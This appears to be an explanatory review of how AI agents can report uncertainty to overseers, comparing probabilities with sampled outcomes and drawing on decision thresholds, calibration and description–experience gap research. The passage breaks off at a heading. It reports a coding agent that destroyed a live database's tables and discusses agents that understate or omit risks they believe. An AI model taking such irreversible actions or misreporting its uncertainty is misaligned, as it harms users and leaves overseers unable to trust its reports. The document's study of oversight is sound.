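# Showing sampled outcomes versus stating probabilities when AI assistants report uncertainty to overseers

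## What an overseer needs from an AI's report of uncertainty

AI agents, today mostly large language models connected to tools, carry out tasks by running code, changing files, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents first ask an overseer, the person who approves, refuses or corrects what an AI assistant does or predicts. An agent that is unsure how an action will turn out can state a probability, such as "4% chance of data loss", or show sampled outcomes, which are concrete results drawn from the range it expects, such as 20 short accounts of how the action might go. Psychologists have found that people weigh the same risk differently depending on the format, most of all when the bad outcome is rare. Few studies have compared the formats for overseers of AI agents, and most of the evidence comes from lotteries, medicine and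 weather forecasting.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agents get permission before any action that uses up resources, cannot be reversed or might go against the user's preferences. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent tidying a server deletes project documents that the user had meant to review. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a real case from July 2026, in which a developer reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had dropped all 22 tables of a live database while repairing its structure. The developer had given the agent access to the database and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Asking more often is not a full remedy, though. In another of the paper's examples, a user gets dozens of updates a day from an agent and overlooks the important one.

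### The migration example

Suppose a coding agent asks to run a database migration, a script that changes how a database arranges its records. If the migration works, it saves the overseer 1 hour of manual work. If it fails, it destroys records that take 49 hours to restore. The true chance of failure is 4%. Refusing the request neither saves nor loses time.

The expected result of approving is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 49 = −1 hour, so the overseer should refuse, even though the migration would work 24 times out of 25.

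In general, if an action brings benefit B when it works and loss L when it does harm, which happens with probability p, then approving it has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, and refusing it has a value of 0. The two are equal when p = B/(B + L), which here is 1/50, or 2%. This is the decision threshold, above which refusing is better than approving.

Doctors and weather forecasters use the same reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies it to treatment under an uncertain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that paper's result as a rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The formula fits the migration if refusal takes the place of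 treatment. Refusing a destructive run spares 49 hours and refusing a good one forgoes 1 hour, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 49), again 2%. In forecasting, *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) advises taking a precaution when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. For the migration that ratio is 1/50, because refusing forgoes the hour that a good run would have saved, and a destructive run leaves the overseer 50 hours worse off than a good one.

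The threshold depends on the overseer's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for people who count harms and benefits differently. An overseer who minds a lost hour twice as much as they welcome a saved one has a threshold of 1/99, about 1%. The same paper warns against double counting, which would happen here if the 49 hours were an average that included migrations that went well, rather than the loss once the records are gone.

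An agent could report the 4% in any of these forms:

| Format | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "This migration has a 4% chance of destroying records." |
| Frequency | "Of 100 migrations like this one, 4 destroy records." |
| 20 sampled outcomes | "Runs 1–12: completed, 1 hour saved. Run 13: customer orders erased, 49 hours to restore. Runs 14–20: completed, 1 hour saved." |
| Chart | 25 dots, each standing for 4% of the probability: 24 above "1 hour saved", 1 above "49 hours lost" |

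An overseer who knows the 2% threshold can compare the percentage with it directly, but neither the percentage nor the frequency supplies the hours needed to work out the threshold. The sampled outcomes supply those hours and show what destruction would consist of. However, a set of 20 can't represent 4% exactly, because 4% of 20 is 0.8. The set in the table suggests 5%, and another set drawn from the same expectations might contain no failures. *LProp* (2026), a paper on how agents pass uncertainty from one step of a task to the next, similarly argues that a score alone leaves out the alternatives behind it, which later steps need in order to revise a judgment. That finding concerns software reading the score, but a human overseer who gets only "4%" also lacks those alternatives.

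### Four links from the world to the decision

Getting from the migration to the overseer's answer involves four things: what will happen, what the AI believes, what it reports, and what the overseer concludes and does. The AI's "belief" here means only the probability that its own predictions support, whether or not it reports that probability. The AI can predict badly, it can misreport its belief, and the overseer can misread the report or act on it badly. Any of these failures can occur without the others.

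Suppose a safer migration carries a 1% risk, the AI believes and reports that figure, and the overseer approves. Approving is the right decision because it gains 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.5 hours on average, even though the migration will destroy the records one time in a hundred. A single bad outcome is therefore poor evidence that a person or system made a mistake.

If the true risk is again 4% but the AI believes it is 1% and faithfully reports that, the overseer does the sum correctly, expects to gain half an hour, approves, and loses an hour on average. The July incident shows how easily such a false belief could arise. The agent's command took the address of a disposable "shadow" database, but the address it received was that of the live one. Prisma, which makes the migration tool, explains on its blog that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. An agent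 that mistakes one address for the other can sincerely report almost no risk.

The report can also misstate what the AI believes. The AI may believe the risk is 4% but write "1%" or "this should be safe", or not mention risk. Such reports lack what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called consistency. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), he distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast; quality, the match between the forecast and what happens; and value, the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy as calling the complete omission of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". An agent that has doubts but asks only "Run migration?" is inconsistent in this way.

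The last step can fail even when the AI reports the probability it believes. If the AI reports a 4% risk, the overseer may read it as "96% safe" and approve, or may approve without reading it. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Some errors are harmless. If the AI believes and reports 10% when the true probability is 4%, the overseer still correctly refuses, because only an error that crosses 2% changes this decision. Errors can also cancel. An AI that believes 1% but pads all its reports to 4% produces the right refusal by accident, so a good decision does not prove that the AI's belief was accurate or that its report matched its belief.

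Even a correct warning can come too late to be useful. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a study of when to steer agents mid-task, notes that predicting failure accurately does not by itself make intervention effective. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention advantage" for the gain from stepping in now instead of letting the agent continue. If an earlier command has erased the records, the probability of failure is 100%, but the advantage of refusing the next command may be zero.

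### Calibration and the Brier score

A single report of 4% can hardly be judged right or wrong, since the migration either destroys records or does not, but a long run of reports can be. Stated probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Suppose an agent attaches a 4% risk to each of 200 migrations over a year. If 8 of them destroy records, the agent is calibrated at that level. If 20 do, the true rate is 10%, and the reports understate the risk by 6 percentage points.

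*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) describes the harm done by underconfidence and overconfidence, using a cancer-diagnosis system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates its chance of error at more than 5%. If the system is underconfident, it fills the doctor's limited time with cases it had right. If it is overconfident, patients get treatment they do not need or miss treatment they do. For the migration, turning down a good run forgoes only 1 hour, while letting through a destructive one loses 49.

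An agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping an overseer tell a dangerous migration from a safe one. If it knows only that 4% of all migrations fail, it can say "4%" every time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a score that rewards both calibration and telling the two apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. After a report of 4%, a migration that works scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016, and one that destroys records scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216. An agent that believes the risk is 4% therefore expects a score of 0.96 × 0.0016 + 0.04 × 0.9216 = 0.0384 if it reports 4%, and 0.0393 if it reports 1%. An agent always gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, which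 makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

The next table compares three agents on the same 100 migrations, 4 of which would destroy records. The overseer approves any migration with a reported risk below 2%.

| Agent's reports | Calibrated? | Brier score | Overseer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all 100 | No | 0.0400 | Approves all: 96 − 196 = −100 hours |
| 4% for all 100 | Yes | 0.0384 | Refuses all: 0 hours |
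| 0% for 80 safe ones; 20% for the other 20, which include the 4 destructive ones | Yes | 0.0320 | Approves 80: +80 hours |

The Brier score splits into three parts that account for these differences. Lin and colleagues describe them as a penalty for miscalibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term fixed by the base rate. Here the base rate adds 0.0384 to every agent's score. Miscalibration adds another 0.0016 to the score of the agent that always reports 0%, while sorting the migrations subtracts 0.0064 from the score of the agent that does so.

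A difference of only 0.008 in the Brier score goes with a difference of 180 hours. Palmer and Richardson cite a 1966 result, also by Murphy, that helps explain this. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a standard benchmark, equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose ratios of cost to loss are spread evenly from 0 to 1. That is a good reason to use the score when users are varied. But an even average gives only a twentieth of the weight to thresholds below 5%, the range that matters for overseeing rare disasters, so a respectable Brier score is weak evidence that an agent's reports will serve an overseer whose threshold is 2%.

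### Chance in the world and gaps in the AI's knowledge

A 4% chance that a database migration will ruin the records can have different origins. The connection might drop during 4% of migrations and ruin the records each time, and the AI could not find out beforehand which runs will fail. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the world. Or the script might be harmless on a test copy but destroy the records in the live database, and the AI is 96% sure that the address in its settings belongs to the test copy. The address already points to one or the other, but the AI does not know which. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce.

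An overseer who must answer at once can ignore the difference, because approving loses an hour on average either way. The difference matters when there is time to check. If someone can confirm the address in 15 minutes, checking first and running the migration only if it is safe saves an average of 0.96 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.71 hours, which is better than approving or refusing outright. Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors the same third option, testing, with its own pair of thresholds. Here, the thresholds are about a 0.5% chance that the migration is unsafe, below which the overseer should approve without checking, and a 75% chance, above which checking takes more time than it saves on average. A check like this doesn't help against a dropped connection, but a backup would reduce the loss.

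The overseer needs to know where the uncertainty comes from as well as how large it is, but a single number doesn't show the source. Lin and colleagues match each source to a response: an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the decision over, and an unreliable tool calls for a repeated query or a second source.

Reporting separate numbers for epistemic and irreducible uncertainty may not be enough either. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers' definitions of the two kinds contradict each other, and one of their examples resembles the address problem. A learner has narrowed the possibilities to two: either an event is certain or it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means how many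 remain. They also cite measurements in which estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. And when an agent can ask questions, an answer may remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. They propose that agents explain why they are unsure, what the options are and what information would help. An overseer who reads "I have not confirmed that this address is the test copy" knows what to do next, which would not be clear from a pair of percentages.

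### Uncertainty about answers and about effects

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models concerns answers to questions. An agent's mistakes can be harder to correct than a wrong answer, since a wrong command may permanently delete records. An agent can also be confident that its work is correct but unsure what effect it will have. For example, it may be 99% confident that a migration script contains no programming errors but have little idea whether another program is writing to the database at that moment. An overseer who takes "99% confident" to mean a 1% chance of data loss would be mistaken, because the figure covers only errors in the script.

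The wording of an action is also a poor guide to its effects. Methods that compare an AI's repeated answers can group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. But Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. If two migration commands differ only in the address, one might save an hour while the other loses a database.

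Actions also come in sequences, and the risks of the individual steps do not determine the risk of the whole. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which one coin flip decides two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Similarly, suppose the migration runs in two steps, each with a 1.5% risk of destroying records. If both risks come from the same doubtful address, the total risk is 1.5% and the overseer should approve. If they come from separate faults that never occur together, the total is 3% and the overseer should refuse. The agent would correctly report a 1.5% risk for each step in both cases.

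## How people weigh risks they read about and risks they observe

A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor can read the same figure, but has also given the vaccine to many children and has probably never seen a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) used this case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to explain how two people with the same statistics might disagree. The parent makes a decision from description, choosing after reading the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The doctor can also draw on experience. In a decision from experience, a person chooses after observing outcomes one by one, without learning the probabilities. The systematic difference between the choices people make in these two cases is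 called the description–experience gap.

An overseer who reads "4% chance of data loss" is in the parent's position, and one who looks through sampled outcomes is closer to the doctor's. However, the participants in the experiments below were people, many of them students, who chose between lotteries for small sums of money. The experiments on the gap did not involve overseers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) looks for a similar gap in language models' own choices.

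### Three ways to observe a risk

In a typical experiment, a person sees two buttons on a screen. Each button stands for a lottery whose prizes and odds the person does not know, and each click draws one outcome at random. Researchers use three versions:

- Free sampling: clicks cost nothing and pay nothing. The person tries both buttons in any order, for as long as they like, and then picks one of them for a single draw that pays real money.
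- Partial feedback: every click pays or costs money from the start, and the person sees only the result of the button they pressed. Trying the less familiar button may cost money, but avoiding it means learning nothing about it.
- Full feedback: every click counts, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid, so people can learn about both options whichever they choose.

A comparison group reads the prizes and odds and then chooses.

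All three versions have counterparts in the migration example. Running the script on copies of the database before deciding is free sampling. Approving live migrations and seeing what happens is partial feedback, because an overseer who refuses a migration never finds out whether it would have destroyed records. If every refused migration also ran on a copy, the overseer would have full feedback.

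### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three of six problems each. Half the students read the odds, and half sampled outcomes freely. Each point was worth 2 cents.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
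| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem in the top row is most like the migration. A gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure loss of 3, yet twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading. In the 80% gambles, the rare outcome is getting 0, and the students who sampled again chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every row except the fifth. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

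The usual explanation of the choices people make after reading about risks comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It assumes that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. A common formula for the weight is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Small probabilities get too much weight if γ is below 1 and too little if it is above 1.

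Approving the migration with a 4% risk loses an hour on average. Suppose an overseer applies such weights to the probabilities but counts the hours at face value. With γ = 0.7, the 4% counts as 9.5% and the 96% as 87%, so approving seems to lose 3.8 hours and the overseer rightly refuses. With γ = 1.3, the 4% counts as 1.6% and the 96% as 98%, so approving seems to gain 0.2 hours and the overseer wrongly approves.

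Overweighting can also lead to worse decisions. When the true risk is 1%, approving saves half an hour on average, but an overseer with γ = 0.7 treats the 1% as 3.8% and refuses.

These weights describe people's choices, which may not reflect their beliefs about the odds. Someone may choose as if a loss with a 10% chance were rarer than it is because they think it is rarer, because they have never seen it happen, or because they know the odds but give the loss little importance. Much of the later research tries to distinguish between these explanations.

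### How large the gap is

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from free-sampling experiments and variants of them. The data sets contain 45,239 choices from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 choices from description by 2,208 people.

They measured the gap in two ways. The first was whether people chose as if the rarest outcome, when its probability was 20% or less, had less weight after sampling than after reading. By this measure, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points. The second was the share of choices that prospect theory predicts correctly with its usual weights, which was 13.4 percentage points lower after sampling than after reading. The two definitions made the same prediction for only 67% of individual problems, but both showed a gap in most data sets.

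The averages combine two kinds of choice with very different gaps. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the gap was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer outcomes. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared under the first definition and shrank under the second. Wulff and colleagues suggest that if both options contain rare outcomes, underweighting one can cancel underweighting the other. Two studies supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options, so the evidence on these choices is also narrower than it appears from the totals.

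Similar differences appear when people learn from real payoffs. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) report that under partial feedback the gap averaged 22.7 points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7.9 points when both options were risky.

### Small samples

People who can sample as much as they like stop early. The median in the meta-analysis was 20 draws across both options, and 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of trials, the person never saw at least one possible outcome, usually the rare one.

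Even people who see a rare outcome tend to see it less often than its probability implies. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a lottery in which one outcome has a 10% chance. About 285 people would see that outcome exactly twice, the expected number, while 323 would see it more often and 392 would see it once or never. In their experiment, 25 students sampled a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. Twelve saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. Only 6 of the other 13 did.

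A small sample can also make a rare outcome look too common. Someone who draws five times from that lottery and sees one loss has observed a 20% loss rate. Sampling errors like this exaggerate the difference between options. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs people had observed for the two options typically differed by 40%, whereas the true averages in the described problems differed by 19%. This makes the choice feel easier and may be one reason people stop sampling so soon.

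Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole gap. They reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies each student had observed instead of the true odds, and found that most choices then agreed with prospect theory. They also repeated the sampling experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, people who sample overweight rare outcomes just as readers do, but many have seen too few of them.

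### What remains when the frequencies match

If Fox and Hadar are right, the gap should disappear once people observe a rare outcome exactly as often as its stated probability implies. Researchers have tried to arrange this by requiring 100 draws, fixing the sequence to match the odds, or giving each reader the frequencies that another participant had sampled. In the experiments of this kind that Wulff and colleagues collected, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with results from 3.5 to 26.1. Most choices in experiments that fixed or matched the draws included a sure option, so it is fairer to compare the 14.8-point average with the 20-point gap for such choices.

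Some of these remedies can create trivial agreement. If a participant never drew the 32 in a lottery, the reader shown matching frequencies chooses between "0 for sure" and "3 for sure", and the two people will agree simply because 3 is more than 0. Wulff and colleagues therefore also searched their data for trials in which the observed frequency was within 10% of the true probability. A gap remained across the 3,681 trials they found, and it appeared in five of the six problems with at least 40 such trials. This suggests that small samples are a major cause of the gap, but not the only one.

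A second possible explanation is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more influence than earlier ones. Rare outcomes seldom appear among the last few draws, so recency would reduce their influence even in a long sequence. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

The larger data set complicates this explanation. Wulff and colleagues found recency when people chose when to stop drawing, but not when the experimenter set the number of draws. If forgetting caused recency, it should have been stronger in the fixed sequences, which were usually longer. More plausibly, people stop soon after an outcome that makes up their minds, so their last draws tend to agree with their choice. The researchers note that stopping this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare outcomes.

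Recency can also have a "wavy" effect when people choose repeatedly and see the results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes this pattern, which Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported in 2015. After a rare event, people's sensitivity to it falls to a low about three trials later, then rises to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event, as if they thought it was becoming due again.

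The third candidate is that people weigh a probability differently when they have learned it from experience, even if they know it accurately. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 concluded that people underweight the rare outcomes they have observed and 14 that they overweight them. The disagreement comes partly from the kind of choice. When people chose from experience between a risky option and a safe one, weights close to the observed frequencies fitted their choices best. People might make such choices without thinking about probabilities, by averaging the payoffs they have seen from each button and picking the button with the higher average.

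Another part may be an artefact of averaging over people. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, illustrate this with a group in which everyone draws five times from a lottery with a 10% chance of a prize. Suppose half never see the prize and half see it once. Their observed rates are 0% and 20%, which average to the true 10%. But with γ = 0.7 in the formula above, those rates get weights of 0 and 25.6%, which average to 12.8%. A person who reads "10%" gives it a weight of 16.8%. The sampling group therefore seems less sensitive to the prize, although everyone uses the same formula.

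Aydogan and Gao avoided this by having participants draw every outcome from a finite set without replacement, so the outcomes each participant saw matched the exact probabilities. Some experiments with such complete samples have found no significant gap, some have found a gap in the usual direction, and some have found one in the opposite direction.

### Samples as weaker evidence

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that a sample and a stated probability differ in content as well as in form. Someone who reads "20%" knows the rate, but someone who sees one success in five draws can only estimate it, even though 20% of those draws succeeded.

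They illustrate the difference with a manager who can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above 1/6, or 16.7%. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% can be sure that launching is better on average. Another manager has seen one of five launches succeed. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a 26% probability that the true rate is below 16.7%, which would make the old product better on average. That doubt might make the second manager more cautious, even if people have no bias in how they weigh rare events.

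The same calculation applies to 20 sampled outcomes of the migration. If one of them is a failure, there is a 6.5% probability that the true risk is below the 2% threshold and that approving is right. An overseer who trusts a statement that the risk is 4% has no such doubt. The calculation assumes that all failure rates are equally likely at the start, which is unrealistic for migrations, since few people would think a 90% failure rate as plausible as 1%. But any reasonable starting assumption would leave some uncertainty after 20 draws.

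Klingebiel and Zhu used three groups to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of observing it. One group sampled freely, another read a record of the draws by someone in the first group, and the third read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible, and the draws stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Across two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, people who read records gave rare outcomes less weight, judging by their choices, than people who read probabilities, and people who drew the samples themselves gave them even less. The difference between reading probabilities and reading records made up 33% of the gap between reading probabilities and sampling.

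This division is approximate. The remaining two-thirds, which would reflect the experience of drawing, was not statistically significant in either experiment when the researchers compared the odds of a choice that underweighted the rare event. They also excluded samples of fewer than five draws and samples in which one outcome never appeared, so their results do not cover people who never saw the rare event.

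Their explanation also has a theoretical difficulty. A manager who cares only about average returns needs to know only the expected success rate. After one success in five, with the same starting assumption, that rate is 2/7, or 29%, which favours launching even more than a known 20% does. If people hesitate because the rate is uncertain, they may be showing ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Still, Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who saw samples responded more to the strength of the evidence than people who were given probabilities, and more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

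### Extreme outcomes

People can respond differently to risks they read about and risks they experience, even when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, offered people a sure 20 points or an even chance of 0 or 40, and the same choice with losses. Participants gambled less for gains than for losses when they read the odds, but more for gains than for losses when they learned the outcomes by opening coloured doors. Missing or underweighting a rare event cannot explain this change, because both outcomes of each gamble were equally likely.

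Later work suggests that people remember the best and worst outcomes in a set especially well and give them extra weight. In the experiment with doors, this would make gambling more attractive when people could gain 40 and less attractive when they could lose 40. Losing the records would be rare and by far the worst outcome of a migration, so the two effects would oppose each other.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested outcomes that were both rare and extreme, with full feedback. One group chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 4 and a 10% chance of losing 40, which have the same average loss. In the second half of the experiment, after seeing many results, people still took the gamble 79% of the time. A second group chose between a sure gain of 36 and a 90% chance of winning 40, so the rare bad outcome was a payoff of 0, which was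 not extreme. This group gambled 91% of the time.

The extremity of the loss seems to have reduced the underweighting by about 12 points without removing it. The comparison is imperfect because one choice was between losses and the other was between gains. But a similar reduction, of about 18 points, appeared when the rare outcome was good. To reproduce the results, Mason and colleagues simulated people who recall only three past outcomes before each choice and are slightly more likely to recall extreme ones.

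### When one option is described and the other sampled

An agent asking for approval might describe the result of refusing ("nothing changes") and show samples of what could happen if the overseer approves. We can't tell from most research on the description-experience gap how people would respond to this mix, because the studies compare people who read about both options with people who sample both.

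In an earlier experiment by Ert and Trautmann, participants read the odds of one lottery, sampled another with the same odds, and chose between them. The higher the chance of winning, the more often they chose the sampled lottery. People would choose this way if they overweighted rare wins they read about, underweighted rare wins they sampled, or both. But the analysis did not account for what each person had drawn, so small samples could have produced the whole effect.

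*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) addressed this in two experiments. In the first, 219 students each made 112 choices between two lotteries. One group read about both lotteries, one sampled both, and one read about one and sampled the other. The researchers then fitted prospect theory's weights to the frequencies each participant had observed, which separates how people use evidence from how much of it they have.

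People who read about both lotteries weighed outcomes and probabilities differently from people who sampled both. But people who read about one lottery and sampled the other weighed them the same way for both lotteries and favoured neither. They also tended to draw more samples from their one sampled lottery than people who sampled both drew from each. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put both options into a common form to compare them.

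This finding is evidence against assuming that an overseer will exaggerate whatever the agent describes and discount whatever it samples. Small samples are still risky, because the weights apply only to outcomes people have seen. A participant who never draws the large loss cannot weight it correctly, however the other option is presented.

### Approving or refusing an agent's action

Refusing the migration has a nearly certain result, while approving it usually saves an hour and occasionally destroys records. Experiments find the largest gap between decisions based on stated risks and decisions based on observed outcomes in choices like this, and the gap grows as the bad outcome becomes rarer. If overseers behave like the participants in these experiments, they will refuse more often when the agent states a small risk of disaster than when they learn about it from outcomes. More refusals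 would help at a 4% risk but do harm at 1%. None of these experiments tested this with an AI, so both the direction and the size of the effect are inferred from lotteries.

A report with 20 sampled outcomes also differs from free sampling in ways that should reduce the gap. The agent decides how many outcomes to show, so the overseer cannot stop after a few reassuring ones. This also makes recency effects less likely, and the overseer doesn't have to remember the outcomes because the list stays on the screen. The closest match in the experiments is Klingebiel and Zhu's group that read a record of someone else's draws. The gap for that group was only about a third as large as for people who drew their own samples.

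The list could still omit the rare failure, but the chance of that depends on how many outcomes the agent draws rather than on the overseer's patience. A sentence saying that records could be destroyed would at least keep the overseer from overlooking that possibility. Klingebiel and Zhu cite experiments in which people who knew all the possible outcomes showed little underweighting of the rare one, or even overweighted it.

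A written outcome might even have too much influence. "Customer orders erased, 49 hours to restore" is one draw from a distribution, but it also describes the outcome far more vividly than "−32" on a button. Hertwig and Wulff discuss evidence that merely presenting an event can increase its psychological impact. In one study, people who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested came to think this was more likely. A single failure among 20 accounts could therefore alarm an overseer more than the lottery experiments suggest. Samples designed to inform people may also work differently from samples people collect themselves.

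The experiments with feedback apply more directly to an overseer who approves migrations every week. Most approvals turn out well, and the overseer learns about the risk from those results and from the agent's reports. An accurate "4%" on every request may not outweigh the good results. Tiede and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had both a description and their own experience of every option relied mainly on experience. If the wavy pattern also holds for overseers, they would be least wary roughly three requests after an accident, although the original participants were pressing buttons, not deciding about databases.

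Refusing actions can also lead overseers to overestimate risk. An overseer who sees an early migration destroy records and refuses all later ones never learns whether those would have worked, so their estimate of the risk can stay too high indefinitely. Running the refused migrations on a copy of the database would supply the missing results.

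## Simulated experience as a way to explain a risk

In simulated experience, a model generates outcomes and people learn about a risk by watching them. People who draw their own samples often stop before a rare outcome appears, which is a major cause of the description–experience gap, but a computer can generate hundreds of outcomes in seconds. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) make the main case for this approach in *Communicating forecasts*. They argue that people estimate frequencies well when feedback is plentiful and unbiased, so forecasters should give decision makers a simulation to run.

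### Counting instead of calculating

Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, tested the idea on seven well-known probability problems. Participants with different amounts of statistical training answered with and without simulated outcomes.

One of the problems was the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. After the player picks a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let the player switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, but many people think it makes no difference. Someone who plays 30 simulated games and always switches will win about 20 of them, so they can learn the answer by counting even if they can't derive it.

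In a second experiment, participants made investment decisions using a regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Experts also misread such analyses. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth showed a standard regression output to 257 academic economists, and many underestimated the uncertainty. For example, an investment might gain 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 across individual results. With enough data, the analysis can show almost certainly that the average gain is above zero. Yet if the results follow a bell curve, about 38 of every 100 investors lose money. A reader who looks only at the average could miss this, but 100 simulated investments would make it plain.

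In both experiments, even people without statistical training drew accurate conclusions after watching simulated outcomes, and many preferred this format. The 2015 article also reports that simulation improved both trained and untrained people's inferences.

These results support simulation when people would otherwise have to work out a probability. The pair's 2011 article, *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, states this comparison in its subtitle, "Kind Experience versus Nontransparent Description". A simulation adds less when an agent reports that a migration has a 4% chance of destroying records, because that statement is already fairly transparent. It would help more if the agent gave a separate risk for each step of a long task, since those figures do not determine the total risk. Simulations of the whole task would show the total directly.

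Hogarth calls a setting "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when feedback is misleading or missing. His example of a wicked setting is a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would get typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease. A simulation of the Monty Hall problem is kind because its programmer knows the rules of the game. But an agent that wrongly believes a live database is a test copy would produce hundreds of harmless simulated runs, and an overseer who saw them would become confident in an estimate of the risk that is too low.

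### The investment risk tool

In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (2013), Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley compared four ways to explain a risky fund: numbers, sampled returns, a chart, and a "risk tool" that combined them. Users sampled possible returns with the tool, which added each one to a chart until the chart resembled the full distribution. Across five experiments with 936 people, those who used the tool tended to put more money into the risky fund. They also saw the fund as less risky, and felt better informed and more confident.

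People drew only 14.5 returns on average, so small samples might have distorted what they learned. To avoid this, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) made everyone draw 130 returns in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*. Their 105 students first read about five investments, ranging from a guaranteed return to an unprotected share index, and chose one. They then sampled returns and chose again. About 35% switched to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one. Students who chose more risk did not, on average, regret it after seeing their results.

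The index fell by more than 20% in 9.4% of the years used, so 130 draws should include about 12 such falls. Three-quarters of the students saw between 8 and 16, so unrepresentative samples can't easily explain the shift towards risk.

Taking more risk does not by itself show better understanding, though. The risky fund in the 2013 experiments had the higher average return, so a tool that only made people bolder would also have improved their average results. Being bolder would be a mistake for a migration whose 4% risk exceeds the 2% decision threshold.

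### A larger test with a rare crash

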